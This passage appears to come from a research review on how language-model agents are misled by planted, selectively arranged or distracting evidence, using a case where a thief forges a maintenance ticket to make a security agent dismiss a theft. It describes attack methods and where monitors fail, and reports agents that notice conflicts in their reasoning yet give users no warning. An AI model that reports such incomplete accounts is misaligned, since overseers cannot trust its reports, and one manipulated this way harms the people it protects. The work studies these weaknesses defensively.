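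The warnings lowered every tested model's belief in the claims. GPT-5's average belief in hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 was the analyst, to 3.37 when GPT-5 was, and to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B was. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, which may explain why it did best. In practice, a defender will rarely have the same model as the deceiver and know that they match.

Wan and colleagues did not test the defence on honest evidence, where it is likely to fail. The analyst is instructed to warn whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, and honest evidence for a true claim also does this. The researchers also tested whether GPT-5 could recognise the intent behind the evidence, and reported about 99% success. But the categories were direct support, indirect support and other, so the test showed only that GPT-5 could recognise supporting evidence, which is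 much easier than recognising deception.

In the finance case, an analyst with these instructions would warn about a maintenance ticket whether a thief or an administrator had written it. Because the warning is equally likely either way, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's belief that the ticket is genuine. If it does lower that belief, it does so for real backups too, and the agent escalates more false alarms.

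Some of the benefit may also come from facts the analyst model learned in training. One published warning cites the lack of credible historical scholarship behind a false claim that an X-ray of a portrait revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie to be a woman. The model could not draw on similar background knowledge to assess a claim about a private company's backup schedule.

### True fragments and a false link

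*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested selective evidence, in which every fragment is true. The study used 1,090 rumours that circulated on Twitter during six events in 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the Germanwings plane crash. For each rumour, a system called Generative Montage selected true reports about the event and arranged them as a short series of posts. Each post had to agree with the source records, and none could present the rumour as an established fact.

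Fourteen models read the posts. Before seeing the rumour, each model gave its account of what had happened and its confidence in that account. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. Each model did both steps five times per rumour.

One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The seven posts report that the attack began, that Merabet was stationed outside, that there was a confrontation, that a hashtag with his name spread, and that he had died. The model accepted the rumour in all five runs. It had reported a confidence of 0.92 in its first step, and its reason was that the timeline suggested an early encounter.

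The posts establish that Merabet was present early on and that he died. For the rumour to be true, nobody can have died before him, and no post gives the order of the deaths. Merabet appears near the beginning of the story, so a reader can easily assume that he died near the beginning of the attack. A careful reader might consider the rumour somewhat more likely after learning that he was there from the start, but would not treat it as established.

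The same thing could happen in the finance case without any forged records. Suppose the company really announced a new storage provider, a real backup job runs every night, and the network log correctly shows an upload at 2:10. None of these records shows that the backup job made the upload, so an agent that reports "the nightly backup sent the folder to the new provider" has added that link itself.

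Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B at 55.4% and Claude 4.5 Haiku at 42.4%. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues gave three small models 158 of the rumours with and without the posts. Under the same instruction to judge by the evidence, the models called the rumours true in 0% to 5.5% of readings without the posts and in 57.2% to 89.0% with them.

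Models often accepted the rumour even after reporting high confidence in their own account of the event, which they gave before seeing the rumour. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended in acceptance after the model had reported a confidence of 0.8 or more in its own account.

These results leave it unclear whether better models resist selective evidence. Acceptance fell from 91.5% to 76.7% to 42.4% across three generations of Claude's small Haiku models, and it was lower in the full GPT-4.1 (65.9%) than in its smallest version (85.5%). But among the Qwen2.5 models, acceptance rose with size. All fourteen models tested are small or old compared with the best models of late 2026, and the decline in Claude may have continued.

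Some acceptances may also have been reasonable, because the researchers included unverified rumours as well as false ones, and an unverified rumour may be true. In another of their examples, the rumour is that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, and one of the posts mentions reports of his conversion. A model that answers that the posts support this rumour has some basis for its answer. The second step also asked whether the posts supported the rumour, and a model can answer yes without treating the rumour as certainly true.

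### Votes, judges and reasoning prompts

Running an agent several times and taking a majority vote does not reliably catch such errors. When Hu and colleagues counted a rumour as accepted only if at least three of the five runs accepted it, groups of related models still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but all five runs read the same posts in the same order, so the misleading arrangement affected every run.

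A separate model, acting as a judge, read the posts together with the five reports and their reasons. It accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of rumours. It could have checked which post established the disputed link, but it usually didn't. The judge was a small model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, and a stronger one might have done better.

Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning slightly increased acceptance, from 67.8% to 70.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% in DeepSeek-R1-7B. Such prompts are therefore not a reliable fix, but results from two small models on a single event are weak evidence about longer reasoning in general.

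Deleting the post that was most influential on its own had a limited effect. Across 223 sets of posts, it changed six small models' verdicts from true to false in 15.5% of cases on average, compared with 4.8% for deleting a random post. Moving the influential post into ordinary coverage of the same event did not consistently raise the models' belief in the rumour. Much of its effect evidently depended on the posts around it, so an investigator who looks for one bad record may not find one.

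Influence is also a poor sign of deception. Hu and colleagues built artificial cases in which they could calculate exactly what the evidence established. The influence of posts varied at least as much when they proved the conclusion as when they only suggested it. A filter set to catch unusually large variation would have flagged 81% to 100% of the cases where the posts proved the conclusion.

### A monitor that checks for direct support

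Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that looks at support instead of influence. For each post, GPT-4.1-mini decides whether it would establish the claim by itself if accurate, makes the claim more plausible without establishing it, counts against the claim, or has no bearing on it. The monitor then calculates how strongly the posts as a whole promote the claim:

promotion = (establishing posts + suggestive posts − opposing posts) ÷ half the number of posts, rounded up

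It limits the result to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if promotion is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. Suppose four of the seven posts about Merabet are suggestive and the other three have no bearing on the rumour. Half of seven, rounded up, is 4, so promotion is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. No post establishes that he was the first victim, so the alarm is raised. In a set of seven posts, two suggestive ones are enough to raise it if nothing establishes or opposes the claim.

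After an alarm, the model reads a fixed warning that the posts are consistent with the claim but do not establish it. The model can also answer "uncertain", which was not an option before. The researchers tested this on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, each presented with posts that the same system had arranged to promote it. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points in four small models. When the researchers replaced the real people and places with invented ones and generated new posts, the gains were 5.6 to 13.7 points.

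This test included true claims, unlike the test of Deceptive Intent Shielding, so its results are much more informative, though still modest. Both "false" and "uncertain" count as correct answers for a rumour, so a system that never accepted a claim would get all 158 rumours right and all 80 true claims wrong, an accuracy of 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models reached between 68.3% and 76.8% in the version with invented names, and lower accuracy in the version with real names. Nobody tested the extra answer option without the warning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the monitor.

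True claims often failed the monitor's test. GPT-4.1-mini found a post that established the claim in 38.8% of the sets for true claims and 6.3% of the sets for rumours. Many true conclusions follow from several observations together, and the monitor does not combine posts. This would be a serious limitation in a security investigation, where an agent may need login, process and network records to work out who sent a file.

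The monitor also treats every post as true. If a forged ticket labeled the 2:10 upload as the finance backup, the monitor would treat the benign explanation as established and would not raise an alarm. The monitor can therefore help against selected true facts, but catching a well-made fabrication would require checking who wrote the ticket.

### Acting on a claim without believing it

A model may answer as if a claim were true because the prompt seems to call for it, not because the model believes the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, give the clearest evidence for this distinction. They wanted to train a model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, because safety researchers sometimes want to see how a model would behave if, for example, it believed it was not being tested. The model before this training is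 more relevant here.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was given false facts and asked questions whose answers depended on them. Before further training, the model acted on the false fact in 30% of its responses on a set of 80 facts. In most of these it named the prompt as its source, with a phrase like "the provided facts state". It acted on the fact without naming a source in 8% of responses. In a separate test with simple questions, training on ten thousand other facts raised the share of responses that used the fact as the model's own knowledge from 9% to 86%.

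Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it is inclined to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. In the untrained model, these words came up much more strongly with a false fact in the prompt than with no fact at all. In the trained model, they came up about as strongly with a false fact as with a true one.

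The untrained model therefore seems to have represented the false facts as false even though it sometimes acted on them. This evidence is limited because words associated with falsehood are only an indirect sign of what a model believes, and the lens results come mainly from one small model. The untrained model also did not usually write text asserting the false fact, so the researchers took the main readings while it processed text written by the trained model. Readings on the prompt alone gave similar results.

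A score of 4 in MisBelief could mean that GPT-5 believes the claim, or that it thinks the evidence supports the claim. Neither MisBelief nor the Generative Montage experiments distinguish between these possibilities. The results from Jeripity Venkata suggest that the second is common. With the wrong document still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 returned to its own answer in most cases when instructed to, so the document had not erased its knowledge.

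The difference affects which remedies could work. If a model goes along with a claim that it registers as false, a better instruction may be enough, or a tool that reads its internal activity may reveal the disagreement. Neither will help if the model really believes the claim. But when an agent dismisses an alert, the thief benefits whether or not the agent believes the benign explanation. In early trials with simulated workplace scenarios, Sutradhar and Roger found that small models often acted as if statements in an ordinary prompt were true, even without the special training.

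### Private networks and the choice of evidence

Because an agent has no memory of events on a private network, its own knowledge would not contradict the false ticket, and instructing it to rely on that knowledge would help little.

Models may be easier to mislead when the subject is unfamiliar, but how much easier is uncertain. In the film questions, models were harder to mislead about well-known facts than obscure ones, which suggests that memory protects them. In MisBelief, GPT-5's average on hard claims with revised evidence was 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sport, though Wan and colleagues think that safety training on health topics explains the difference better than memory does. But in the Generative Montage experiments, acceptance hardly changed when Hu and colleagues replaced real names with invented ones and left the rest of the text alone. It stayed at 57.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and went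 from 89.0% to 87.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Those models were apparently making little use of memory even with the real names, so an unfamiliar network might not make them much easier to mislead.

One category in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, invented events dated after the model's training data ends, resembles facts about a private network. Even their trained models tended to name the prompt as the source of these facts, probably because they remembered nothing related to them. An agent with the same habit would write "according to the ticket, this was a backup", so a human reviewer could at least see where the claim came from. The agent itself would still have to doubt the ticket before it checked who had opened it.

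The model could not make that check in any of these experiments, because the researchers chose the evidence. It could not ask for an account history, phone a manager or search for a record that a thief had forgotten to forge. A real agent can do some of these things, so its error rate may be lower than the rates reported here. It can also make errors that these tests cannot detect, such as searching only for more signs of a backup or ending the search after finding the first one.

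## Noticing contradictions within the supplied evidence

A thief who plants a maintenance ticket usually cannot edit every other record in the company, so a false account often contradicts something else in the file. To benefit from this, an agent needs three separate abilities: finding a contradiction when asked to look, noticing one unprompted while working on a verdict, and reporting it instead of silently choosing one record. Models are much better at the first than at the other two.

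### Solving a case and checking a file

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave six models short descriptions of taxpayers and asked how much tax each owed. In 108 versions of these descriptions, they inserted a sentence that contradicted a stated fact. One description says that Alice and Bob file separately in 2017 and also that they file jointly. The model could return a number, or no answer if the facts did not settle the question. In a separate call, the same model read the same text and was asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent.

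The table covers the four models that solved about nine in ten of the unaltered cases.

| Model | Gave no answer to contradictory case | Gave the answer to the unaltered case | Flagged the contradiction when asked to check | Flagged a contradiction in an unaltered case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
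| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% | 4.4% |

GPT-5 mini calculated Alice's tax as $6,621, as if the extra sentence were not there. When asked to check the same text, it named the two conflicting statements. By contrast, when the researchers removed a necessary figure such as Alice's income, the four models almost never gave the original answer. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a model can continue past a contradiction by picking one of the two inputs, whereas a missing fact leaves a step of the calculation with no input.

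The answer format in this experiment did not let models add a comment to their best estimate, so the results do not show whether they missed the contradiction or noticed it and answered anyway. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) allowed comments, but it tested conflicts between two instructions, not between pieces of evidence. Models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked about it directly. In ordinary answers, they acknowledged it in 22%, mentioned some tension in 36% and gave no sign of it in 42%.

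One remedy is to check for contradictions in a separate step. When Sadowski and Chudziak withheld the answer whenever this check found a contradiction, the four models gave no answer in 77% to 83% of the contradictory cases. Accuracy on the unaltered cases fell by at most about 5 percentage points.

Even a low false alarm rate matters if contradictions are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 files contain one. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 mini would flag 39 files with a contradiction and 52 without, while Qwen3.7-Plus would flag 38 with and 7 without. The question put to the model also has to be narrow. Across all six models, the check reported missing facts in 80% of the unaltered cases, so an agent that stopped at every reported defect would rarely finish.

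### Conflicts that the user never hears about

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) examines models' reasoning as well as their answers. It tests conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training, not between two documents, so it is more relevant to reporting conflicts than to cross-checking documents.

The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on exam questions in health, psychology and economics. It kept only the questions that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer to each question. In one example, a man with a stab wound to the chest needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the document recommends draining the space around his lungs.

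In a multiple-choice test, which also used questions from two older collections, each model wrote a justification of two to four sentences before its answer. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications mentioned it. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so they detected some conflicts that they didn't report. Claude mentioned it more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

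When models went wrong, they usually adopted the document's answer without mentioning any conflict. Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned the conflict and adopted the wrong answer anyway. In all five models, mentioning the conflict was strongly associated with keeping the correct answer, but this does not show that making a model mention conflicts would make it more accurate.

Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks, such as updating an emergency department's protocol from the document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Raising the stakes of the task barely changed how often they flagged a conflict. The plausibility ratings came from the same five models, and medical experts might have rated the documents differently. Still, this pattern is a problem for investigators, because they most need warnings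 about convincing forgeries.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found a wider gap in agents. They altered the results that 14 models received from web searches and from a tool that runs code. When an agent adopted an altered result, its final answer warned the user only 4.2% of the time, or 1.5% without one model that gave warnings unusually often. Yet the reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong number from the code tool, and in most of those runs it also contained the correct number. These percentages exclude runs in which an agent noticed the problem and rejected the result.

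Instructions helped only a little. In six of the models, a prompt to report conflicts lowered the adoption of altered search results from 75.4% to 72.0%, and a prompt to verify them with further searches lowered it to 70.0%. The verification prompt worked better with the code tool, where it lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%.

An analyst supervising such an agent should therefore read its report and also search its reasoning for doubts. Systems that pass a summary from one model call to the next, like that of Eilertsen and colleagues, can lose a doubt before the final verdict.

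Conflicts between two supplied records may be harder still. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which models given conflicting passages preferred the one that agreed with their memory. A model can't use memory to choose between records from a private network, so its choice must depend on something else, such as the records' wording or its expectation that a backup is more likely than a theft.

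### Contradictions between documents and inside long ones

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) tested whether five models could find contradictions between documents. It used 1,080 pairs of texts built from a database of facts, each pair containing one to four contradictions. The models detected a contradiction in 65% of pairs on average, from 38% for Mixtral 8x7B to 84% for GPT-4o-mini. They located every conflicting passage in only 41%.

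The location score is more informative than the detection score in this test because every pair contained a contradiction. A model that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect detection score, and the test could not measure false alarms. The location score is also more useful to an analyst, who needs to know which two records to compare. When a pair contained more contradictions, the models found it easier to detect that something was wrong but harder to locate every contradiction.

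The distance between conflicting documents seems to matter little. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), most models detected contradictions as well or slightly better when the two documents were far apart in the input. The models found contradictions between a pair of documents most easily and those inside a single document least easily.

The amount of text matters more. In MAGIC, models became worse at both detecting and locating contradictions as the texts got longer. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) edited stories so that a later part contradicted a fact from the opening, and mixed them with unaltered stories. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all the models did little better than chance at telling which stories contained an error. About half the stories had no error, so a model could not do well by flagging every story.

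More documents do not necessarily make a contradiction harder to find. *TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on courtroom scenes from detective games. In each scene, the model read about 21 pieces of evidence and six statements by a witness, and had to find a statement that a piece of evidence contradicted. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded in 45.7% of scenes. Accuracy did not clearly fall as the number of possible pairings of evidence and statements grew, but it fell as the contradiction took more steps to derive.

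However, the models in this test were told that a contradiction existed. An agent that has to decide whether there is one has more chances to raise a false alarm with each added record. A file of 100 records contains 4,950 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs would raise about 50 false alarms.

Whether a model notices a contradiction also depends on how central the contradictory detail is. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in machine learning papers and had AI systems write ordinary peer reviews, without telling them that anything had been planted. Their own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of contradictions in a paper's main claims in at least one of four reviews, about four times the rate of the next best system. All the systems caught fewer contradictions in details further removed from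 the main claims. If agents behave similarly, they will notice conflicting evidence about whether a backup happened more often than conflicting evidence about where an engineer was standing.

Artificial contradictions may also be unusually easy to detect. Teo and colleagues' system identified a similar problem in only 26% of papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors.

### An engineer who was not in the building

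Some contradictions appear only after several steps of inference. Suppose the ticket in the finance case names an engineer, Lind, who will supervise the backup on site from 2:00 to 3:00 on Tuesday morning. The agent also has the log of the building's door badges. Neither record denies anything in the other, so the agent has to derive the clash:

1. The staff directory assigns badge 4417 to Lind, so both records concern the same person.
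2. Badge 4417 left the building at 18:12 on Monday and next entered at 8:47 on Tuesday.
3. Nobody can enter without a badge, so Lind was outside between those times.
4. The ticket puts Lind inside the building at 2:00 on Tuesday.
5. Both systems use local time, so 2:00 falls within the absence.
6. Lind cannot have been inside and outside at once. Either one of the records is wrong, or an assumption about the badges or the clocks is.

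The agent can use the assumptions behind the contradiction to decide where to look next, though the contradiction alone does not show which record is wrong. If Lind supervised the work from home, there should be a remote login. If a colleague took over the shift, that person's badge should appear in the log. If someone held the door for Lind, a camera may have recorded it. If the ticket had named Lind only as the person responsible, the records would not contradict each other.

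Sadowski and Chudziak found that models had more trouble with conflicts that exist only under certain conditions. The four models in the table flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts between filing jointly and filing separately, but only 30% to 59% of those between having a child and having no dependents. A child counts as a dependent only if it meets conditions on age, residence and support, so some of these apparent misses were correct.

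Reasoning models can be very good at noticing contradictions when the text states every necessary fact. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which models read statements about the relative positions of places on an invented map. The statements could not all be true, and the models could either infer a position or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of cases and the reasoning model o4-mini in 99%. Low detection rates from older models may therefore be weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

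The badge case also requires knowledge that neither record contains, such as how the doors work. This makes it more like the courtroom scenes, where most models did worst on contradictions about time or cause. In one scene, shots were fired just after midnight on 25 December, according to the evidence, but a witness says they came right after someone said "It's almost Christmas!" To notice the contradiction, a reader has to work out that Christmas had already begun when the shots were fired.

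### Consistent lies and honest disagreements

A thief who reads the duty roster can name an engineer who was in the building, and the ticket will then agree with the badge log. Selective evidence is even harder to catch by checking for contradictions, because true statements cannot contradict one another. Such a check would have found nothing wrong with the accurate posts about Ahmed Merabet.

Genuine records often disagree, too. Colleagues swap shifts without updating the ticket, people enter the wrong date, and two systems' clocks drift apart. The size of the gap can help identify the cause. A drift of a few minutes could explain why a ticket records a backup as finished at 2:08 when the transfer began at 2:10. Explaining Lind's absence would require an error of almost seven hours, which is too large for drift, though a wrong time zone setting might produce it.

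How much a clash with the badge log should change the verdict depends on how often genuine and planted tickets each clash with it. The example below starts from the earlier 72% probability of a benign explanation, which was based on the ticket alone, and assumes that every ticket found in a theft is planted. Its clash rates are invented.

| Genuine tickets that clash | Planted tickets that clash | Benign explanation after a clash | Benign explanation after no clash |
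|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 82% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% | 76% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 72% |

If the records are orderly and the thief is careless, a clash is strong evidence of theft, but finding no clash only raises the probability of a benign explanation from 72% to 82%. If the records are careless, a clash is only weak evidence. If the thief has checked the roster, the comparison gives no information either way. The company can estimate the first column by comparing its old tickets with its old badge logs, but it has no similar data for the second.

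## Irrelevant material and longer reasoning

Before an agent can compare the maintenance ticket with the badge log, it has to find both among thousands of distractors, which are records unrelated to the transfer.

To measure the effect of distractors, researchers take a question with a known answer, add material that leaves the answer unchanged, and record how far accuracy falls. The results are easier to interpret than those on fabricated evidence, where researchers have to work out how much a careful reader's confidence should change. A distractor should not change it at all, so any fall in accuracy beyond chance variation is a fault in the model.

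### From school arithmetic to logic puzzles

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added single sentences to 100 easy arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model has to give Jessica's age. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

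The models were OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the problems they had solved in the original form, they solved at most 18% in every version with an added sentence. This is a strict measure, because a single wrong answer counts as a failure. The size of the numbers in the added sentence made little difference, but how much wording it shared with the problem mattered. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information improved their accuracy.

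This test is now too easy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models kept high accuracy on it even when they reasoned at length.

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. A model reads rules and facts, for example about food or students, and labels a conclusion true, false or unknown. The distractors are extra rules that share terms with the real ones but can never change the correct label. If a real rule covers food that is perishable and served hot, a distractor might cover food that is perishable and wrapped in foil. The table shows accuracy with no distractors and with twenty.

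| Model | No distractors | 20 distractor rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% |

Qwen3-32B still scored 75.7% when Zheng and colleagues replaced the twenty rules with a similar amount of meaningless filler, so the extra length did not cause the fall.

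The best models of early 2026 therefore lost almost no accuracy on this task, while others lost a tenth to a third of theirs. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar divide on competition mathematics problems with text altered in 13 ways. Frontier models were mostly robust, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts, and open-weight reasoning models had average accuracy drops of up to 54%. This benchmark changed the form of the problems without adding irrelevant facts, so it supports the comparison only indirectly.

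### Large losses in *Lost in the Noise*

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets. The datasets contain questions about retrieved documents, difficult reasoning problems, tests of social bias and of attitudes such as self-preservation, and customer service tasks that require tools. The researchers ran each of the 2,766 examples in four versions: clean, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that a model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows each model's average score.

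| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

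Lee and colleagues report a drop of "up to 80%", which is the relative fall in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average score from 32.4 to 6.3. Their averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can pull down sharply. Much of the drop comes from the model's score on retail customer service, which fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the model's eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss from hard negatives is 29% by an ordinary average and 38% by the harmonic mean.

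These losses are still large, but they vary widely between tasks. Hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. The paper attributes a fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the test of social bias to random distractors, but in its results 60.5 is the score with hard negatives, and the score with a random document is 90.0.

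The researchers then sorted the distractors into five groups by how closely they resembled the question. As the resemblance grew, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the amount of text alone does not explain the extra reasoning. Lee and colleagues think a model mistakes similar text for useful text and reasons about it.

Giving the models tools and letting them work in several steps improved their results on clean input but worsened them with all three kinds of distractor. Prompting had little effect, changing the average by less than 7% in seven of nine comparisons. Training worked better. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B without its reasoning mode scored 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training that rewarded correct answers, and 33.4 after training that also rewarded quoting the useful part of the input. Yang, Huang and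 colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, also found that training on problems with strong distractors helped, including on kinds of problem the training had not covered.

### Resemblance matters more than quantity

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid found much smaller effects. They gave sixteen open-weight models a chain of four rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on) with random strings of letters as names, and mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules. Fifteen of the sixteen models still answered at least 95% of the questions correctly with 32 irrelevant rules, and nine did so with 128. The worst result was 65%, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 irrelevant rules. Each accuracy figure comes from only twenty trials, so a single error lowers it by five percentage points.

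The irrelevant rules shared no names with the chain, so a model could start from the given fact and follow matching names to the answer without judging whether an irrelevant rule mattered. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the distractors shared terms with the real rules, and 20 of them harmed most models more than 128 unrelated rules harmed most models here.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, also found that the closest distractors did the most harm. They added three kinds to Bangla arithmetic problems: quantities that belong to other people or things, other properties of the same objects, and actions that somebody planned but cancelled, or took and then reversed. The first kind caused the most errors, between 46% and 94% depending on the type of model.

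An agent in the finance case should therefore have little trouble ignoring thousands of logins to a mail server. Records of another transfer from the same department on the same night are more likely to confuse it.

### Does longer reasoning protect a model?

There is evidence that longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to reject an irrelevant item and to build it into its argument. In a logic puzzle, for example, the model can follow an irrelevant rule for a few steps, find that it does not lead to the conclusion and drop it. But if the model builds the item into its argument, later steps may treat it as established.

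The clearest evidence that reasoning protects against distractors comes from Zheng and colleagues, who ran the same models with reasoning on and off. With twenty distractors, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.5 points without reasoning and 2.6 with it, while GPT-5.4 lost 13.4 and 1.7. Reasoning is not sufficient, however, since Qwen3-32B lost 26.4 points with reasoning on.

In the Bangla problems, distractors lowered the scores of standard models by 3 to 41 points and those of reasoning models by 14 to 20. The standard model that lost only 3 points had solved just 26% of the original problems, so its score had little room to fall. With distractors, the reasoning models solved 63% to 71% of the problems, while the standard models solved at most 54%. The reasoning models also wrote about five times as much. This comparison is weaker than the one between modes of a single model, because the reasoning models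 were from a newer generation. Islam and colleagues found no general advantage for reasoning models. Five of their nine reasoning models and four of their seven standard ones stayed at or above 95% throughout.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*. They added true but irrelevant details to 506 images and asked models the original questions about them. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, and five reasoning models that other teams had trained from it lost 8.1 to 12.8. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL lost 4.0 points and the standard version 1.2. The models mentioned the added detail much more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly (53% against 9% for GPT-5). But GPT-5 lost only 3.6 points, half as much as the older GPT-4o, so reasoning models are not always more easily misled.

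Gema and colleagues varied how long models reasoned. In a typical question, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and is asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When the distractors were snippets of computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed stable with the probability statements and improved with longer reasoning when the distractors were code.

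In the written reasoning that leads to these errors, a model starts with the irrelevant numbers, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the numbers to try to use everything in the prompt. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* suggests that a model's own earlier reasoning can have a similar effect. When open-weight models solved several unrelated problems in a row, they did worse on the later ones.

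Longer reasoning may not be the cause of some errors attributed to it. Gema and colleagues asked models for a set amount of reasoning in one test. In another, they let the model decide how much to write, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second test produced the largest fall in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractors. But confusion could cause a model both to write more and to answer incorrectly. The same doubt applies to *Lost in the Noise*, where similar distractors led to both longer reasoning and lower accuracy.

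The results on logic grid puzzles strengthen this doubt. When the models chose their own length, all nine did worse in their longer answers. When the researchers asked for more reasoning on the same puzzles, four models improved and five showed no clear trend. Claude's decline on the counting questions is harder to dismiss, because it also appeared when the researchers set the length. They told the model to use its whole reasoning allowance, which is unusual, but the decline remained when they said it could stop early.

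Reasoning seems to help most when a model cannot answer well without it and can use rules to check whether an item is relevant. It can hurt when the model would already answer correctly without it, as in the counting questions, or when the prompt doesn't show how much weight an item deserves.

In another experiment by Gema and colleagues, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, and Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on them when it answered at once. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became worse. The problem largely disappeared when the prompt included eight or sixteen other students with their actual grades.

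An investigation contains both kinds of question. Working out whether the badge log contradicts the ticket takes several steps that an agent can check, so longer reasoning should help. Deciding how much it matters that the finance department was short-staffed that week is more like predicting grades. An agent may judge this better if it can compare the case with earlier alerts whose causes are known, although none of these studies tested this.

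How a model reasons may matter more than how long it reasons. Al Nazi and colleagues trained a model to write each problem as a network of calculations and to mark every quantity as needed or irrelevant. Distractors lowered the larger version's score by 12 to 14 points, which was about the same as or slightly less than the drop for the reasoning models, and it wrote about a ninth as much as they did. In a simpler version of the training, the irrelevance marks alone added 5 points when distractors were present and less than 1 when they were not.

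### Confusion and false conclusions

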